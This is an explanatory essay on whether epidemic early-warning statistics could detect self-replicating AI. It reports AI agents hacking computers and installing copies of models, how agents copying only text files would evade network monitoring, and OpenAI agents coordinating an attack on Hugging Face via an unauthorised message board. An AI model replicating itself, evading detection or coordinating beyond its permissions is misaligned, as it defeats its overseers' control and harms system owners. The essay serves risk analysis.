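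How quickly defenders remove copies matters as much as how skilled the AI is at making them. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a contained test in which an agent completed all the steps of copying itself to another machine in about 37% of attempts. If each success adds one copy, R is 0.74 when defenders remove half of all copies in the time an attempt takes, and 1.85 when they remove a fifth. The test didn't measure the removal rate on real networks, so it can't show whether R would be above or below 1 for such an agent.

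Crawley and Tanaka's main result concerns systems that work together. If the systems share discoveries, the chance of success rises with their number, and so does R. The table uses the values from their example, in which 20% of attempts must succeed for the population to hold steady.

| Systems working together | Chance that an attempt succeeds | R |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 16% | 0.8 |
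| 463 | 20% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1.4 |

The indicators would fail if escaped AI systems could sustain their growth only above some threshold in group size. Groups of 16 would die out quickly however often they escaped, and the record of those escapes would show no slowing down. An escape of 1,000 systems would grow from the first day, even though no individual system had become more capable. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy model and don't claim that current systems are near such a threshold. The data are also limited. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cyber tasks cover groups of up to 16.

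An incident record also needs a definition of a copy, as disease surveillance needs a case definition, because the value of R depends on what counts as a copy. Crawley and Tanaka count any AI system that joins the population, including one that was already running elsewhere. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents that consist of a few text files and use a language model to think, so they can spread by copying only the files, not the model.

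### Replication in tests

*RepliBench*, published in 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests models on the component tasks of replication. AISI argues that a model that fails any of them probably can't replicate on its own, but that passing all of them doesn't guarantee that it can. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that success on component tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. A 2026 summary of that report by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*, adds that there was no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

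Complete replication in a test came next, although an earlier study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), had already claimed it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the American group Palisade Research had AI agents break into other computers and start working copies there. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% within a year.

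The conditions were easy. Euronews (2026) reports that the researchers had planted security flaws in the target computers, and the agents knew which machines to attack. Models such as Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they installed a different model, Qwen. Their success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the second generation would copy itself, because Qwen would have to make those copies.

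Other researchers have since reported replication on a more realistic but still contained network, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). The newest evidence is Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which tested whether models could spread across cheap devices such as television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

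Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură* describes an experiment on a virtual network in which a model spread another model to all eight available machines in four of five runs. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the announcement. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the likelihood of such spread was unknown but not zero.

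There seems to be no record of self-copying AI spreading in a sustained way outside a test environment. Crawley and Tanaka (October 2026) present their theory as a prediction of a takeoff that nobody has observed.

### Why the Hugging Face incident doesn't count

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent investigation that found roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. OpenAI had started these agents itself. They coordinated with each other, but an attack plan spreading among agents already running is different from copies spreading to new machines.

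Wu and colleagues treat such episodes as epidemics in which an unsafe plan passes from agent to agent. In that model, R would be the number of other agents that each agent persuades to follow the plan. The experiments tested one part of this model. Agents took prohibited actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases when they had to continue another agent's unsafe work. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe a plan spreading by itself through a series of agents.

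A count of "AI incidents" that combined self-copying with coordinated attacks would have no single reproduction number (R), so an increase in coordinated attacks could be mistaken for a sign that copying was close to becoming self-sustaining.

### R could rise in months or overnight

The indicators depend on R rising slowly, but AI capabilities have risen quickly. The mumps alarm's half-life of 156 weeks is long enough for the length of tasks that AI can complete to double about nine times, at the four-month doubling time now cited. UK AISI wrote in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete had been doubling every few months and that the pace had increased.

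Task length is only a proxy for R, which also depends on how many machines are vulnerable and how fast defenders remove copies. Palisade's success rates are a closer but still rough proxy. If they rose smoothly from 6% to 81% in a year, they doubled about every three months. If R rose in proportion, it would go from 0.5 to 1 in three months. In a long record, those months would make up only about 6% of the data behind the mumps alarm. An alarm with a shorter half-life would respond faster but would have fewer counts to calculate from.

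R is also unlikely to rise smoothly. It could jump when a developer releases a stronger model that anyone can download, or when somebody discovers a flaw in a common device, and it could drop when manufacturers repair the flaw. If R goes from 0.6 to 1.3 in a day, the earlier counts can't reveal the change. The first successful replicator might also start with R above 1, as COVID-19 did, leaving no approach to the threshold to detect.

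The copies may not all have the same R either. Anthropic expects that a realistic worst case would involve a swarm of different models on different hardware, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*. Each kind would have its own R, as each of the four dengue serotypes does, and combining their counts could hide the one whose R was approaching 1.

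### Too few counts and changing detection

The Kericho test used 137 monthly counts and the pertussis test about 250. There appear to be no documented escapes that led to self-copying outside a test, and the indicators have nothing to measure in a series of zeros, as with an absent dengue serotype. Even if such incidents began tomorrow, it would take more than 11 years to collect as many monthly counts as in Kericho, and the AI systems at the end of that record would have little in common with those at the beginning.

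Detection would also change during those years. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) offers a free detector for AI agents that run on company computers without approval. As more companies install such tools, they will find more agents, even if R and the number of escapes stay the same. The indicators could then rise, as they did when O'Dea and Drake simulated better reporting. Public attention can have the same effect, because companies may look harder and disclose more after a widely reported incident, much as health workers in Madagascar reported many patients who probably did not have plague.

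How easily defenders can detect a replicator also depends on what it copies. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said that moving hundreds of gigabytes of model weights through a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. Agents that copy only text files would create very little. If replicators shifted from copying weights to copying text files, the number of reported incidents could fall while the actual number rose.

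Investigators could also misclassify incidents. Wu and colleagues describe about 18,000 posts on a public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used a public wiki, but in other cases nobody may be able to confirm such a claim. Investigators could also count ordinary malware that uses an AI model for a single step. Measles simulations by Arnold and Ferrari suggest that such errors do the most damage when the lookalikes come in waves of their own, as malware campaigns often do.

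Escapes would probably not occur at a steady rate. A published tool could prompt many people to release replicators in the same week, and one escape could involve thousands of copies. Either would raise the variance of the counts without any change in the reproduction number.

### No outbreak to learn from

Every alarm in the disease tests depended on some knowledge of what an outbreak looks like. Researchers had either records that ended in an outbreak or a model whose parameters they could estimate from earlier epidemics. Neither exists for self-copying AI, so nobody can calculate an alarm's sensitivity or check its threshold.

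Brett and Rohani avoided the need for real outbreaks in training by using simulations. Simulating replicators would require values for κ and μ outside the laboratory, which nobody has measured. *Detecting Shadow AI* includes a threshold model for unapproved agents inside a company, but it states that the parameters are unknown and does not claim that any organisation is above the threshold. With so little to constrain the simulations, an alarm trained on them could easily fail on real data, as the 500-point network did in Edmonton.

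Records of conventional botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices, could provide a partial trial of critical slowing down as a warning sign. They contain real outbreaks and quiet periods, with imperfect detection. But conventional malware lacks an advantage that Zhou and Freeman attribute to an AI replicator, the ability to work out how to use an unfamiliar device. A worm also usually begins to spread when somebody releases it, so its record may contain no slow rise in R. The trial would mainly show how often changes in detection cause false alarms.

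### What replicators would make easier

In some respects, the indicators would suit self-copying AI better than they suit diseases, because it can reproduce quickly. In Palisade's test, Qwen took about 50 minutes on average to make a working copy on another machine, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. At that speed, a hundred generations would take three and a half days, whereas the median record of the second COVID-19 wave in Europe covered about ten generations. A record of a few weeks could therefore cover many generations, and R might change little during it.

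However, short generations are not enough if copies survive for a long time. In the simple model, the decay time is the average survival time of a copy divided by 1 − R. If copies survive for a day, the decay time at R = 0.9 is ten days, which could fit between two model releases. If they survive for six months on forgotten devices, the decay time is five years. The indicators would therefore work best on replicators that defenders already remove quickly. Zhou and Freeman expect replicators on household devices to double only every few days and to be hard to shut down, because there is no central point to switch off.

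Faster copying also shortens the warning time. At 50 minutes per generation, ten generations take about eight hours. Palisade's simulator produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, but it assumed an unlimited supply of weakly defended targets, and Palisade calls the result an upper limit. Weekly counts would be too infrequent to give warning at anything close to that speed.

Computer logs could help because they can record when each copy started and stopped. Analysts could then count the copies running at a given moment, which is the quantity in the original theory and one that case reports don't provide. They could also choose any reporting interval, from a minute to a month. But the logs belong to many different companies and device owners, who would have to share them.

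The logs could also show which copy made which, allowing analysts to estimate R directly. Suppose investigators trace 50 copies to 20 separate escapes, and all the chains have died out. Earlier copies made the other 30, so each copy made an average of 30/50 = 0.6 copies, which is the estimate of R. In the simple model, the 95% margin of error would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. That range is wide, but it requires only 20 traced escapes, whereas variance and autocorrelation would need a much longer record to show a trend. Missing copies would distort the estimate, since a chain with an undetected link in the middle looks like two escapes.

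Researchers can also measure the quantities that determine R in contained experiments, before any escape, but the resulting estimates depend heavily on assumptions. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between AI agents, multiplies measured success rates by an assumed five contacts per cycle and estimates that one compromised agent infects 2.0 to 4.2 others in a single cycle. Assuming that 5% of compromised agents recover in each cycle, it also estimates an R of 21 to 32 for the whole period an agent stays compromised. With one contact per cycle, the single-cycle R would fall to between 0.4 and 0.84, but the whole-period R would still be about 7 to 12 because recovery is so slow. If half the agents also recovered in each cycle, the whole-period R would be about 0.5 to 0.9.

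Crawley and Tanaka propose experiments that would replace more of these assumptions with data. Developers would test gradually larger groups of agents in controlled environments, measure how success rises with group size, estimate the losses, and repeat the work for every new generation of models. This would be expensive, but it addresses the population threshold, which can't be inferred from a record of small escapes.

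### What an alarm or a silence would justify

If an agency tracked incidents of self-copying AI and their variance and autocorrelation began to rise, that would justify an investigation within days. Investigators would first ask whether detection or disclosure had changed, then whether escapes had become more frequent, and only then whether each copy was making more copies. Tracing a sample of copies back to their origin would answer the last two questions better than any further statistical analysis.

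The alarm alone would not justify disruptive measures, such as disconnecting a class of devices or stopping the release of a model. Nobody knows its false alarm rate for AI incidents, and if that rate matched the one in the pertussis test, most alarms would be false unless takeoffs were common. The agency might still choose a sensitive alarm level, because a missed takeoff could do far more harm than a few unnecessary investigations. That choice only makes sense while the response to an alarm causes little disruption.

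A silent alarm would justify almost no conclusions about self-copying AI. In the pertussis test, silence was reassuring because the alarm missed almost none of the places where the disease resurged. With AI replicators, the alarm could stay silent because there had been no escapes, because nobody had detected them, because R was about to jump with the next model, or because a large group would behave differently from the small ones on record. The disease record would not support a company's use of flat indicators as evidence that its models could not spread.

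Evidence of safety would have to come from sources other than incident data. If a model fails the component tasks in *RepliBench*, that gives some reason for confidence until a stronger model replaces it. Measurements of how quickly device owners and network operators remove unauthorised software would stay useful for longer, because they apply to every replicator. They are comparable to immunity surveys, which could have shown the growing danger of DENV-1 in Puerto Rico while no cases were occurring.

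Anthropic's announcement described a rise of slow AI replicators as a "bellwether" for faster and more aggressive ones. This is the closest thing to a proposed early warning for AI replicators, and it is simpler than variance or autocorrelation. The announcement did not give the number that would count as a rise, but because the record is still empty, the first confirmed chain of copies that survives attempts to remove it would be more informative than any trend in the fluctuations.
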